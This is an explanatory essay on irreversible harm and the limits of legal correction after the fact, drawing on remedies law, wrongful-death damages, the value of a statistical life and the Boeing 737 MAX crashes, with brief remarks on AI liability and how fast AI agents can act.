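# Irreversible harm and the limits of after-the-fact correction

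## How harm is corrected after it happens

After-the-fact correction is any response that begins once harm has started or happened, as opposed to control in advance through licences, inspections and bans. Courts, regulators and customers mostly respond to harm this way: courts order damages or repairs, regulators impose fines, and customers buy elsewhere. Most of ordinary economic life relies on such correction, and it works tolerably well for most harms because people can repair or replace what was damaged. It works far worse for irreversible harm, which no available action can undo, or which people could undo only with more money or effort than anyone will spend. Death is the clearest example. A market that a single firm has captured, or a government that has taken over the courts able to check it, can come close to being irreversible.

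### A flooded cellar

Suppose a contractor digging a trench cuts through a water pipe and floods the neighbour's cellar. The water wrecks the boiler, soaks the plaster, and gets into a shelf of books and a box of family letters. *The Inadequate Remedy at Law Prerequisite for an Injunction* (Rendleman, 1981) sorts the legal responses to a wrong into punishing, extracting money and forbidding conduct, and customers can also respond outside the law.

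Damages are money that a court orders the wrongdoer to pay the victim. The neighbour gets the price of a new boiler, the plasterer's bill and the market value of the books. A new boiler heats the house as well as the old one did, so money makes up for nearly all of that loss. But the letters have no market value. Rendleman explains that judges generally measure a loss by what other people would have paid for the thing, which can leave out sentimental attachment to a family home or a pet, for example.

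A fine goes to the government and does not compensate the person harmed. If a contractor digs without checking the pipe maps and floods a neighbour's cellar, fining the contractor does not repair the cellar. The fine is meant to prevent the same mistake on future digs.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. If a contractor floods a cellar where letters are stored, an order to shut the valve limits the damage while the water is still running. A remedial order, which requires the wrongdoer to put things right, can make the contractor pump out the cellar and replaster it, but no order can restore the letters once their ink has run.

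The contractor also loses business, because the neighbour tells others on the street and a few households cancel their jobs. That may hurt the contractor more than the fine does, but it does not compensate the neighbour, and it happens only if people hear about the flood and have another contractor to call.

People use these tools for three purposes. Restoration brings about the situation that would have existed without the harm. Compensation gives the victim money or a substitute for what stays lost. Deterrence uses the expectation of a penalty to influence what people and organisations do beforehand.

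A tool can do one of these jobs well and another badly. If the contractor's insurer pays the damages, the neighbour may be fully compensated while the contractor faces little more than a higher premium. If the neighbour's own insurer pays, the contractor may never hear of it. A heavy fine can deter every contractor in town but still leave the victim with a ruined cellar. An order to pump and replaster restores most of the cellar, but if the work takes the contractor only an afternoon, he will dig the next trench no more carefully. A record fine is therefore evidence only of deterrence, and weak evidence even of that, because it may still be smaller than the profit from the wrong.

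In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), New York's highest court deliberately chose compensation without restoration. Neighbours had sued over a cement plant. The judges agreed that the plant was a nuisance and that money was an inadequate remedy, but they awarded damages and refused to stop the plant. Obeying an injunction would have cost the company far more than the neighbours had lost, Rendleman reports, and the judges feared that the neighbours would use the threat of closure to extract a settlement far above their losses. The damages deterred pollution only by putting a price on it. Even compensation is doubtful in pollution cases, because the industrial growth that fouls the air around a house can also raise the price of the land, and a calculation based on market value may then show hardly any loss.

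Lawyers disagree about whether making a wrongdoer pay damages is enough. Some argue that a party who gains more from breaking a contract than from completing it should be free to break it and pay the other side's lost profit, because resources then go to whoever values them most. Rendleman accepts this kind of reasoning only up to a point. He argues that some interests matter too much for a court to let a wrongdoer "buy injustice", and the examples he cites include the mistreatment of prisoners and school segregation, which would continue if a court only awarded the pupils money.

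### The ideal of full reparation

Lawyers usually trace the ideal of full reparation to the *Case Concerning The Factory At Chorzów* (1928), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. Poland had seized a nitrate factory in Upper Silesia from its German owners, in breach of a 1922 convention, and Germany sued. The judges held that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out "all the consequences of the ..." and bring about the situation that would probably have existed without it. The wrongdoer must return what it took or, if that is impossible, pay what its return would be worth. In either case, it must also pay for any remaining loss.

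Reparation aims for the situation that would exist now if the wrong had never happened, which may be better than the situation just before it. If the neighbour had been about to let the cellar as a workshop, the lost rent counts too. When a state takes property lawfully, it owes the value on the day of the taking, plus interest. In the Chorzów case, Poland had no right to take the factory even if it paid, so the judges based compensation on the factory's value at the time of payment and added the other losses from the seizure. They reasoned that otherwise an unlawful seizure would cost no more than a lawful one.

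Torres (2021), in *Revisiting the Chorzów Factory Standard of Reparation*, recounts that Poland had run the factory for more than five years and it was no longer the same business in economic or legal terms, so Germany dropped its request for return and asked for money. The judges left the amount to a later judgment, but the two states settled first. Although this is the leading case on wiping out a wrong, it ended without the return of the factory, in large part because of the time that had passed.

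The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, used the same order in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 35, a state owes restitution unless this is materially impossible or would impose a burden "out of all proportion" to the benefit. The exception for burden is why a sensible definition of irreversible harm has to consider how burdensome the harm would be to undo, as well as whether it can be undone.

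Torres doubts that international practice follows the ideal very closely. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a system of locks on the Danube, but Hungary abandoned its part and Czechoslovakia diverted the river in response. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found both sides in the wrong, but thought that ordering the original scheme back into force would be "altogether out of touch with reality" and encouraged them to negotiate. The remedy was simpler when Belgium issued an arrest warrant for a serving Congolese foreign minister, who had immunity. The same court ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant, which is usually much quicker than reversing a river diversion.

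English judges apply the same ideal in everyday cases, but their default remedy is money. i-law's *Damages in tort*, a chapter for construction lawyers, opens with Lord Blackburn's rule from *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co* that damages are the sum that will put the injured party in the position they would have been in without the wrong. The House of Lords called this the "broad general principle" in *British Transport Commission v Gourley*. In that case, an injured man's lost earnings came to £37,720 before tax and £6,695 after it. The Lords chose the smaller sum because he would have paid the tax if the accident had not happened. German law instead starts with a duty to restore, and turns to money where restoration is impossible or disproportionately expensive, or where the victim of an injury or property damage prefers it.

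Results fall short of the rule in either form. Rendleman gives two American examples. Judges have treated the lost profits of a new business as too speculative to award, and they award nothing for the aggravation that a broken contract causes.

### Why societies wait for the harm

Despite these shortfalls, waiting for harm before acting has an advantage, because most trenches cause no flooding. A city that required a full engineering review before every dig would delay thousands of harmless jobs to stop the few that would cause harm, whereas damages fall only on the contractors who hit a pipe.

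People also know more after harm has happened. A day after a dig, anyone can see which pipe broke, how far the water went and what it ruined, while an inspector could only guess beforehand. The difference is larger with new technology. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that even highly sophisticated catalogues of AI risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in real-world use. In Tran's reading, scholars have still focused mostly on prevention and comparatively little on who should answer for the harm and how victims get redress.

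American courts' rules favor waiting until after harm occurs. A plaintiff who wants an injunction must first show that money would be an inadequate remedy or that the injury is irreparable, and Rendleman takes this requirement to mean that judges should sometimes allow an injury and award compensation later. Critics call it immoral for a judge to do nothing while a wrong occurs and then merely compensate the victim.

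The critics' case is strongest where money is a poor substitute for what was lost. Avoiding needless restrictions on harmless activity is a real gain, but it has to outweigh losses that nobody can make up for. Learning exactly how a harm happened does not undo it, so that knowledge is valuable only if people can still act on it.

### How long correction takes

Correction lag is the time from the start of the harm until a correction takes effect. Suppose the pipe breaks on Friday evening and the neighbour is away until Sunday. Detection, or finding out that there is harm, then takes two days. Attribution, or establishing who caused it, takes a surveyor another week because two crews were working on the street and the pipes are old. Decision, in which someone with authority settles on a response, takes a court nine months because the contractor denies everything. Execution, or carrying out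 the response, takes the plasterer another six weeks. The whole lag is almost eleven months.

Time to irreversibility also starts when the harm begins, and it runs until nobody can restore what the harm damaged. It can be very short in a wet cellar. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, warns that mould can grow on wood, drywall, carpet and furniture that stay wet for more than 24 hours. It advises owners of flooded homes to assume they have mould if they could not dry the house and its contents within 24 to 48 hours. It recommends throwing away wet books and papers that have no special value.

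The deadline for repairing flood damage depends on what was damaged. The neighbour can replace the boiler next week or next year. Mouldy plaster can still be removed later, but it costs more. The letters may be salvageable for only a day. No ordinary lawsuit is that fast, so if anything saves the letters, it will be a friend with a spare key and a pump. The tolerable lag is the longest correction lag that still leaves restoration possible, less a safety margin, and it has to be worked out separately for each thing at risk.

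Any of the four parts can account for most of the lag. Attribution is slow when many parties contributed to the harm. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on a freely available model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives patients inaccurate information, the company is a fairly clear target for legal action in its own country, but the law has not settled whether the foreign developer is also responsible. Because the models are opaque, it is even harder for a victim to prove what caused the injury.

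The speed at which harm happens matters as much as the speed of correction. An AI-run organisation is a firm, agency or other body in which AI agents make and carry out most operating decisions, with few people reviewing each one. An AI agent is software that pursues a task by acting on its own, such as by placing orders or moving money. If a contracting firm of this kind worked from a faulty pipe map, its agents could send crews to fifty streets before the first neighbour came home, while the surveyor and the court would still need as much time as before.

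How far to rely on after-the-fact correction depends first on whether the harm can be undone. If repair is easy and always possible, a slow court does little lasting damage. If the harm can't be undone, or can be undone only for a while, the next question is whether the threat of a penalty will keep people from causing it. If that threat is too weak to trust, correction works only if detection, attribution, decision and execution can all be completed while the harm is still reversible. If they can't, someone has to hold back the harm in the meantime, for example with an interim measure, a temporary order that preserves or restores a situation while a court decides the full case.

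## Telling harm that can be undone from harm that cannot

Whether people can undo a harm depends on what they valued in the thing they lost. A family that loses an old oak may miss its shade, its timber, or the fact that four generations married under it. The timber is easy to make up for and the weddings are not. So it helps to name the loss first and then ask five questions about it:

1. Does the earlier state still exist somewhere, or could anyone rebuild it?
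2. Who has the power to bring it back, and will they use it?
3. What would that cost in money, effort and time, and would anyone pay?
4. Have other people acted on the changed state since, in ways that now block the way back?
5. If the earlier state cannot return, would a substitute satisfy the victim?

Harm is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, if nobody who could restore it will take on the burden, or if later events prevent a return to it. If a substitute would satisfy the victim, compensation can take the place of restoration, but this does not make the harm reversible.

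### Four losses

Suppose a thief takes £5,000 from a savings account. Any other £5,000 will replace it. The thief can repay it, a court can seize it from his other property, or the bank may refund it. Even if the thief has spent the money at a shop that didn't know it was stolen, the shopkeeper can keep it and the saver can still recover the same sum from someone else. Stolen money is therefore among the easiest losses to reverse, unless the thief can't repay it and no bank or insurer covers it. But the theft can also lead to losses that are harder to undo. If the saver missed the rent and lost a flat, a refund won't bring the flat back once another tenant has moved in.

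Suppose a developer cuts down a neighbour's 300-year-old oak to improve the view from a new house. The neighbour can plant another oak but will not live to see one as old. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes one meaning of irreversibility as the impossibility or extreme difficulty of restoring things "on a relevant timescale", and for a garden that timescale is a human life. Money can pay for the timber and for a half-grown tree that will give some shade within a few years, but it cannot replace the tree that people held their weddings under.

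When medical records leak, the hospital still has every file, but the patient loses control over who knows what is in them. If a clerk emailed the records to one wrong address and the recipient deletes them unread, the patient regains that control. The harm may be reversible for only a few hours, because once someone posts the records online, nobody can find every copy or make an employer forget a diagnosis. Nor can a medical history be replaced the way a bank replaces a leaked card number. Damages may compensate the patient for a lost job, but probably not for the embarrassment of neighbours knowing.

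Sunstein writes that a lost species is "probably" lost forever, which allows for the possibility that laboratories will one day breed something close to it. For now, nobody can recreate an extinct species at any price. A substitute is also hard to define, because there is no single victim to ask. If the species was a pollinating insect, farmers may accept another insect that does the same job, but people who cared about that species in particular would not, and some of them have not been born yet.

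People's later actions can make a harm irreversible even when the physical damage is repairable. The Chorzów factory was still standing when Germany gave up asking for its return. Sunstein discusses a similar worry from *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, considered officials who start a project without the environmental study that the law requires. A court can order the study later, but by then the project may be half built. People are reluctant to tear down what they have built, so the study may come too late to change much.

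### The irreparable injury rule

American courts make a similar-sounding distinction. Their irreparable injury rule allows an injunction only where money would be inadequate, so it is mainly about compensation and can give different results from the reversibility questions. The loss of a stolen family ring can count as irreparable even when the ring can be recovered, because no sum replaces it. Burning a load of ordinary wheat destroys it for good, but the farmer can buy more of the same grade, so the loss is reparable.

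The rule's origin helps explain the mismatch. DiSarro's *A Farewell to Harms* traces it to England, where the common-law courts heard only claims that fitted a fixed set of forms. People whose complaints did not fit petitioned the King's chancellor, whose office grew into a rival court that could issue injunctions. To protect their jurisdiction, the common-law judges forced the chancellor's court to turn away anyone the common-law courts could help. An injury was irreparable if common-law remedies could not adequately address it. The US Congress wrote this limit into the Judiciary Act of 1789, and it survived the 1938 merger of the two systems' procedures in federal courts.

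According to Rendleman, money is inadequate in modern practice if it is a less efficient, speedy and practical remedy than the alternative. An injury is irreparable if money cannot measure, compensate, restore or repair it. He regards inadequacy as a matter of degree, which judges settle by weighing economic, moral and administrative reasons.

The economic reasons are partly about information. If a seller refuses to hand over a unique painting, a court setting damages would have to work out which other paintings the buyer might accept and how much less the buyer would enjoy them. Rendleman cites Anthony Kronman's argument that a court can't learn this at reasonable cost, so any award has a high risk of being too low. Awards can also be too high, and a judge may grant an injunction partly to spare the defendant a jury's guess about the value of something abstract.

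The moral reasons concern interests that people should actually enjoy, whatever the price. In *Bell v. Southwell* (1967), Black voters challenged a racially discriminatory election but could not prove that a lawful one would have turned out better for them. The appeals court ordered a new election even though, on an ordinary calculation of damages, they had lost nothing.

Administrative reasons usually favour awarding money over issuing an injunction. A sheriff can seize and sell a debtor's property without the debtor's cooperation, whereas a judge has to enforce an injunction with threats of fines or prison. Rendleman compares an injunction to a stop sign, which works only if the driver brakes. Still, an injunction can save work if the plaintiff would otherwise have to sue again every time the defendant repeats the wrong.

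### How much the rule decides

In *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, Laycock (1990) went further and argued that the rule was dead. For a book of the same title, he surveyed more than 1,400 cases and concluded that the rule almost never affects the result. He found that when judges refuse an injunction, their real reasons are the interests of the defendant or the legal system. The *Boomer* case fits this finding, since the cost to the company kept the judges from stopping the cement plant.

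I̶n practice the gap between Laycock and Rendleman is narrower than it looks.

Rendleman and Laycock both describe judges who weigh practical burdens under the old label of "irreparable injury." Rendleman thinks the label is still useful when judges consider the right issues, while Laycock wants to drop it and argue about the burdens openly. If Laycock is right, a finding of irreparable injury at the end of a case is weak evidence that the harm is irreversible, since judges reach that finding for almost anything a plaintiff would rather have than money.

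However, Bray (2015), in *The Supreme Court and the New Equity*, counts eleven US Supreme Court decisions between 1999 and 2014 that entrenched the irreparable injury rule. One of them, the patent case *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), made irreparable injury a separate item in the test for permanent injunctions. Boudreaux, in *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, complains that some courts now take "irreparable" to mean "significant". That reading is poorly suited to sorting harms by reversibility. A wrecked lorry may be a significant loss, but its owner can buy another, whereas a few lost letters cannot be replaced, even if they matter only to their owner.

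Laycock's verdict concerns final judgments, and he treats orders issued before trial differently. In a passage quoted in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026), he warns that a court is more likely to err when it acts without a full presentation from either side and without time to reflect. Requiring irreparable injury therefore serves a real purpose at this stage, because it limits hurried orders to cases that can't wait. Bray mentions defendants who might sell a disputed pet, tear down a disputed house or export a disputed Vermeer before the court can rule.

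Perell, in *The Interlocutory Injunction and Irreparable Harm*, writing about Canadian law, makes the role of time explicit. Before trial, he argues, harm is irreparable if the injury and the court's own delay together do more damage than money or any other remedy at trial could make good. This comes much closer to the reversibility questions. The disputed house is still standing on the day of the hearing, and the judge has to ask whether it will be standing at the trial. (The full formula for such orders also takes account of who is likely to win and what the order would cost the defendant.)

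Most federal appeals courts presume irreparable injury when a plaintiff alleges a breach of the Constitution, according to DiSarro. He argues that many breaches cause either no injury or one that damages can adequately redress, so instead of presuming irreparable injury, judges should ask each time whether a remedy after trial would be too late. His approach seems right for sorting harms by reversibility, although *Bell* is a warning against treating a loss that nobody can prove as no loss at all.

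### Sidak's objection

In *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, the economist Sidak (2017) doubts that much business harm is irreparable. He takes most of his examples from patent disputes, in which one firm uses another's invention without permission, and distinguishes three possible meanings of "irreparable".

Calling a harm irreparable might mean that nobody can confidently measure it. In *z4 Technologies v. Microsoft* (2006), the patent holder argued that nobody could calculate how successful it would have been if Microsoft had not infringed. Sidak finds such claims hard to accept now that economists have cheap computing, better statistical methods and far more data. American courts also accept an approximate damages figure if the evidence supports it as a reasonable inference.

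Calling harm irreparable might also mean that it is larger than everything the wrongdoer owns. Sidak replies that bankruptcy law then makes the victim a creditor, who may even end up owning the wrongdoer. He describes a California trade secrets dispute in which a jury awarded a billion dollars. The owner of the secrets settled for damages, a stake in the offending company and the removal of its chief executive.

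In *Irreparable Harm from Patent Infringement*, Sidak accepts "irreparable" as meaning that the harm destroys value instead of moving it from one party to another. If infringement discourages invention, consumers lose products that nobody will now develop, and the infringer does not gain what they lose. He adds that damages can't recreate this lost wealth, because they only move existing money between the two firms.

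Sidak writes only about commercial disputes, and his argument is persuasive there. A company exists largely to make money, so money is usually a good substitute for what it has lost. His argument gets weaker the less the victim's interest is financial, as with the four losses above.

Better measurement helps the robbed saver but does little for the patient. An economist can estimate the wages a patient lost after an employer read the diagnosis. However, courts often set damages by imagining the price both sides would have agreed on beforehand, and Sidak himself points out that there may be no such price, when the least the owner would accept is more than the user would pay. Sidak suspects that this is when judges prefer an injunction, and that they may then say they can't measure the harm. A patient who would not have sold her medical history to a stranger at any price is an extreme version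 of the same case, and more data would not produce the missing figure.

Bankruptcy would not help her much either. A share in the insolvent company that leaked her records might bring her some money, but it would not make anyone forget what they had read. If the harm is the extinction of an insect species, there is no creditor to make a claim on its behalf.

Destruction of value accounts well for the oak and the species. It also explains why the theft of money is so easy to put right, since such theft mostly transfers money without destroying value. But it doesn't account for the family ring. The thief has the ring intact, yet the owner would reasonably refuse its market price and demand the ring itself. So money can be inadequate even where restoration is easy, and the sensible remedy is then an order to return the item.

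### Sunstein's two senses of irreversibility

The Supreme Court touched on the same difficulty in *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987). The justices refused to presume irreparable harm in every environmental case, but said that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages" and is often permanent. They did not explain why money is seldom adequate. Sunstein distinguishes two ideas of irreversibility that people tend to confuse, and either could explain the remark.

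One sense of irreversibility comes from economics and covers losses that people can't recoup, or can reverse only at great expense. A firm that buys office equipment will usually get much less when it resells, whereas it can withdraw money it has put in a bank account. Sunstein draws on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined a government choosing between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to loggers. If officials don't yet know what the forest is worth, logging it now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, while preserving it keeps both choices open. Economists call the worth of that flexibility option value, and it can justify paying something to delay an irreversible step.

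Irreversibility of this kind comes in degrees. Sunstein notes that people can restore even lost forests, though sometimes at a prohibitive cost, and suggests that the useful question is often how much reversal would cost. On this view, a permanent harm is mostly a more serious version of a temporary one.

The other idea, from environmental ethics, concerns the loss of goods that differ in kind from anything money buys. Philosophers call these goods incommensurable, meaning that people do not value them on the same scale as money. Someone who thought of a friend, a beach and a species of elephant as three sums of cash would misunderstand all three. Sunstein adds that being incommensurable does not make a good infinitely valuable. People limit what they spend on visiting friends, and they take some but not all possible precautions for their children.

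This second idea complicates the question of whether anyone can rebuild what was lost. Engineers might replace a wild river with an artificial channel that carries the same water past the same trees. That would restore what a farmer needs for irrigation, but someone who valued the river for its origins and history would still have lost it, even if the copy were perfect. Sunstein's 2017 article *Irreparability as Irreversibility* applies the idea of irreversibility beyond the environment, to privacy, free speech and discrimination.

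Whether a harm is hard to undo and whether money can replace what was lost are separate questions. Specialised machinery may be very costly to resell, but its owner has lost only money. A stolen ring that money cannot replace can be returned at almost no cost. An ancient forest is both hard to bring back and unlike anything its owners could buy instead, so cases like this are the worst to leave to damages.

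### Doesn't everything that happens stay happened?

An obvious objection to sorting harms this way is that every event is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never get that afternoon back.

He answers that it depends on how one describes the act. Any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, as exactly what happened at exactly that time, but then the word no longer distinguishes one act from another. People usually want to know whether they can have the thing they valued again. The tennis player can work tomorrow afternoon instead, which for most purposes is just as good. If he had planned to spend the afternoon with his dying father, he would have lost the same number of hours, but tomorrow might be too late, and the loss would then be irreversible.

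A harm has to be serious as well as irreversible to justify much precaution. Sunstein points out that a pulled wisdom tooth is gone forever and that nobody needs a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. Precautions can also cause irreversible losses of their own.

The objection is partly right, because restoration almost never covers the time in between. If a court returns a wrongly seized house after two years, the seizure was reversible by the test above, but the family still spent two years living somewhere else. The court can make the other side pay rent for that period. If a child grew up and left home in the meantime, though, the rent is only a substitute for time together in the house that the family can't get back.

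## Deaths: what payment can and cannot do

A court can return a seized house, even if late, but it can't bring back someone who has died, so it can only decide which living people get money and for which losses.

Posner and Sunstein recount in *Dollars and Death* (2004) that the common law gave dependants and estates nothing for a wrongful death until many American states passed statutes in the nineteenth century. Wrongful-death statutes let dependants claim the support they have lost. Survival statutes let the dead person's estate claim what the victim lost between the injury and the death, such as wages and medical bills. Most courts now also award something for the victim's pain before death and for the family's distress.

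Suppose a woman killed at 40 would have earned another $2 million before retiring and spent $700,000 of it on herself. Some states measure the loss to her estate, which is about $1.3 million. Others measure the loss to her dependants, so the court works out how much of her income would have reached her husband and children.

Whether families can be compensated for grief depends on the state. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 180/2*, part of the state's wrongful-death law, the money goes to the surviving spouse and next of kin, and a jury may include a sum for their grief. New York still follows an 1847 rule that lets families recover only financial losses, although the estate can claim separately for the victim's conscious suffering, according to Barclay Damon's *NYS Governor Hochul Vetoes Proposed Grieving Families Act* (2023). A parent who loses a small child may therefore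 have very little to claim. Governor Kathy Hochul has vetoed a change to the rule four years in a row. According to *Gov. Hochul Vetoes “Wrongful Death” Bill* from Big I New York, an insurance trade group that urged the latest veto, her reason was affordability, since bigger claims would raise premiums.

None of this money reaches the person who died, even when it is awarded for that person's own suffering. In May 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $49.5 million over the death of Samya Stumo, aged 24, in the second of two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026), the largest part, $21 million, was for what Stumo went through on the flight. Another $16.5 million was for her family's loss of her companionship and $12 million was for their grief.

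The award included nothing for the decades she would otherwise have lived. Lawyers call this hedonic loss, and Posner and Sunstein found only five states that allowed damages for it in 2004. Elsewhere, if someone with no income, spouse or dependants dies without pain, the wrongdoer would ordinarily owe at most the funeral costs. The legal scholar Pressman thinks leaving out hedonic loss may be defensible if the aim is compensation, since the dead arguably can't be compensated, but he objects that it deters wrongdoers too little.

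### The value of a statistical life

When regulators decide whether a water filter or a crash barrier is worth its cost, no one has died yet, so they need to know how much people would pay to make a death less likely. The value of a statistical life is that payment divided by the reduction in risk.

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from something in their water, and each will pay $100 to remove it. Together they pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. None of them knows who would have died. Each has priced only a very small risk, and the $10 million comes only from adding those prices up.

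In practice the figures come mostly from wages. Posner and Sunstein explain that if workers get an extra $600 for taking on a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $6 million, close to the figure several US agencies were using at the time. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, now gives a figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that rate, removing a 1-in-100,000 risk of death is worth $142 per person, and a $20 million road junction that should prevent two deaths is worth building.

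The figure is not the price at which someone would sell their life. A person who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death has not agreed to take $1 million for a 1-in-10 risk, or $10 million for certain death, though all three work out to $10 million per death. Most people would not accept certain death for any sum, since they would not be alive to spend it.

It also matters when the money is spent. If the town spends $10 million on filters, it prevents a death that the water company could not undo by paying the same amount in damages afterwards.

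### Cook and Graham on irreplaceable things

In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, the economists Cook and Graham (1977) worked out how these sums are related. They call something irreplaceable if the owner can't buy anything she regards as equivalent, or wouldn't buy it even after full compensation. Their examples range from family snapshots to the life of a spouse or child.

Write U_b(W) for a person's welfare when she has wealth W and still has the thing, and U_a(W) for her welfare with the same wealth after losing it. Cook and Graham then define two sums:

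- The ransom, R, is the most she would pay to prevent a certain loss: U_a(W) = U_b(W − R).
- The compensation, C, is the least that would fully make up for the loss: U_a(W + C) = U_b(W).

Both sums equal the market price if the thing is replaceable, but they usually differ if it is irreplaceable, partly because she can't pay a ransom larger than her wealth, whereas compensation has no upper limit. If no amount of money would fully restore her welfare, C is infinite. Cook and Graham take an example from the economist E. J. Mishan, who thought that a destitute man might give up his life for a finite sum to save his family from starvation, but would have much less reason to if nobody close to him were in need.

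One of the formulas in their appendix can be applied to a hypothetical case. Suppose a woman with $300,000 might lose the sight in one eye, with no effect on her earnings. Suppose too that her welfare rises with the logarithm of her wealth, and that any level of wealth after the loss is only as good to her as half that much before it. She would pay up to $150,000 to prevent a certain loss, because $150,000 with sight in both eyes is as good to her as $300,000 with sight in one. Compensating her afterwards would take another $300,000. She would pay about $208 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of the loss. That works out to about $208,000 per loss prevented, which lies between the other two amounts.

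Cook and Graham prove that the order is the same for any irreplaceable thing that people will pay more to keep as they get richer, provided they can insure at a fair price. The value of a statistical life corresponds to the middle figure, so it is too low to compensate anyone for certain death, and possibly no finite sum would be enough.

Their result about insurance is more surprising. A cautious person who can buy insurance at a fair price will fully insure a replaceable thing. If the thing is irreplaceable, she does best to move money between the situation where she keeps it and the one where she loses it until an extra dollar does her equal good in both, even if the loss would still leave her much worse off. The woman in the example buys no insurance because an extra dollar would be worth exactly as much to her after losing the eye as before.

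Cook and Graham apply the same reasoning to families. A household would want life insurance on each member equal to what that person brings in, minus their own expenses, plus the cost of the funeral. For a dependent child, that amount would be negative. The parents may love the child more than anything they own, but they don't expect to need more money if the child dies. Going without insurance is therefore poor evidence that people care little about a loss.

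The two economists conclude that courts shouldn't aim at full compensation for deaths and serious injuries, because people would not have chosen to buy that much insurance for themselves, and firms facing such awards would spend more on safety than the reduction in risk is worth. This worry is reasonable only if awards get that high. In a survey of 2001 cases that Posner and Sunstein cite, the median award for a death was $961,000, far below the $5 million to $6.5 million that most agencies were then using to value a statistical life. A typical American award was probably too small to raise the problem, although a few were enormous.

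### Two crashes, 132 days apart

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, attributed both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

- 29 October 2018: Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff in Indonesia, killing 189 people.
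- 7 November 2018: The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive on what pilots should do if a faulty sensor reading made the aircraft push its nose down. The fleet kept flying.
- December 2018: An internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Boeing was working on a fix, and the FAA relied on its directive in the meantime.
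- 10 March 2019: Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 157 people.
- 13 March 2019: The FAA grounded the aircraft, after China, the European Union and others had already done so.
- 18 November 2020: The FAA cleared it to fly again with revised software and new pilot training.
- 7 January 2021: The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. It put the charge on hold the same day under a deal that, as The Texas Tribune (2023) reported, included nearly $250 million in fines and a $500 million fund for relatives.
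- 14 May 2024: Prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the deal. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, a public history of the case, gives the reason as Boeing's failure to set up and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud.
- 5 December 2024: The judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected a proposed guilty plea.
- 29 May 2025: The department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, of which Fortune (2025) put the additional money for families at $445 million.
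- 6 November 2025: O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request.
- 31 March 2026: The Fifth Circuit turned down the families' challenge. It refused to rehear the case that May, as Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reported.

Nobody could undo any of the 346 deaths. Once Flight 610 was in trouble, the harm became irreversible within minutes, too quickly for any regulator to step in. A better design could have saved the people on board, and perhaps an honest account of the software before the aircraft entered service could have too.

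Flight 302 crashed 132 days after the first crash, killing all 157 people on board. If the FAA and its foreign counterparts had grounded the aircraft at any point between the two crashes and kept it grounded until the fix was ready, Flight 302 would not have crashed as it did. Detection was immediate, and attribution was far enough along after nine days for the FAA to warn pilots about the right kind of malfunction. The decision to stop the flights came too late, although the FAA took only three days to make it after the second crash.

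The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. In November 2018 officials had one crash, a drill that they expected pilots to follow, and an alternative that would have been very expensive for airlines. Fifteen crashes over several decades is roughly one every few years, and the fleet was still small, so waiting a few months for the fix may have seemed a modest risk. But the people on board had not agreed to that risk, and once they had died nothing could repair the harm. Boeing's conduct also made the judgement harder. The company admitted responsibility for its employees' deception about the software the FAA had to assess.

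The criminal case could help only later passengers, by changing how Boeing behaves, and it's doubtful that it did this well. The 2024 breach concerned the programme meant to prevent another fraud. O'Connor said the final agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal, but he dismissed the charge because he believed he had no authority to refuse. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*, the department argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape any further punishment. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families had supported the deal.

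The first civil verdict came more than six and a half years after the second crash. The Standard's *US jury* (2025) reported $28.45 million for the family of Shikha Garg, including $10 million for grief. Stumo's family won their $49.5 million six months later. Boeing had already admitted responsibility, so that trial decided only the amount. In August 2026 another jury awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, a UN engineer. All three awards are at least twice the official value of a statistical life, but most families settled for undisclosed sums. Ryan's widow had declined to settle. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026) quotes her lawyer as saying that she wanted accountability from a jury and would not take money from Boeing directly.

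### When there is a next person to protect

Correction after a death can still protect the next person if the same danger remains, someone identifies it, and a remedy takes effect before it kills again. The grounding of the 737 MAX protected everyone booked to fly on one on 14 March 2019. A damages award six years later may have made some other manufacturer more careful, but it otherwise protected no one. If the danger remains, the deadline for correction depends on when the next death is likely, which may be long before a court resolves the case over the first.

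Sometimes there is no later case for an inquiry to prevent. If a dam collapses onto the only village below it, an inquiry may save people who live below similar dams, but it can't protect anyone in that village. If the dam was the only one of its kind, the inquiry may not protect anyone at all. The same is true when a single accident kills everyone exposed to the danger.

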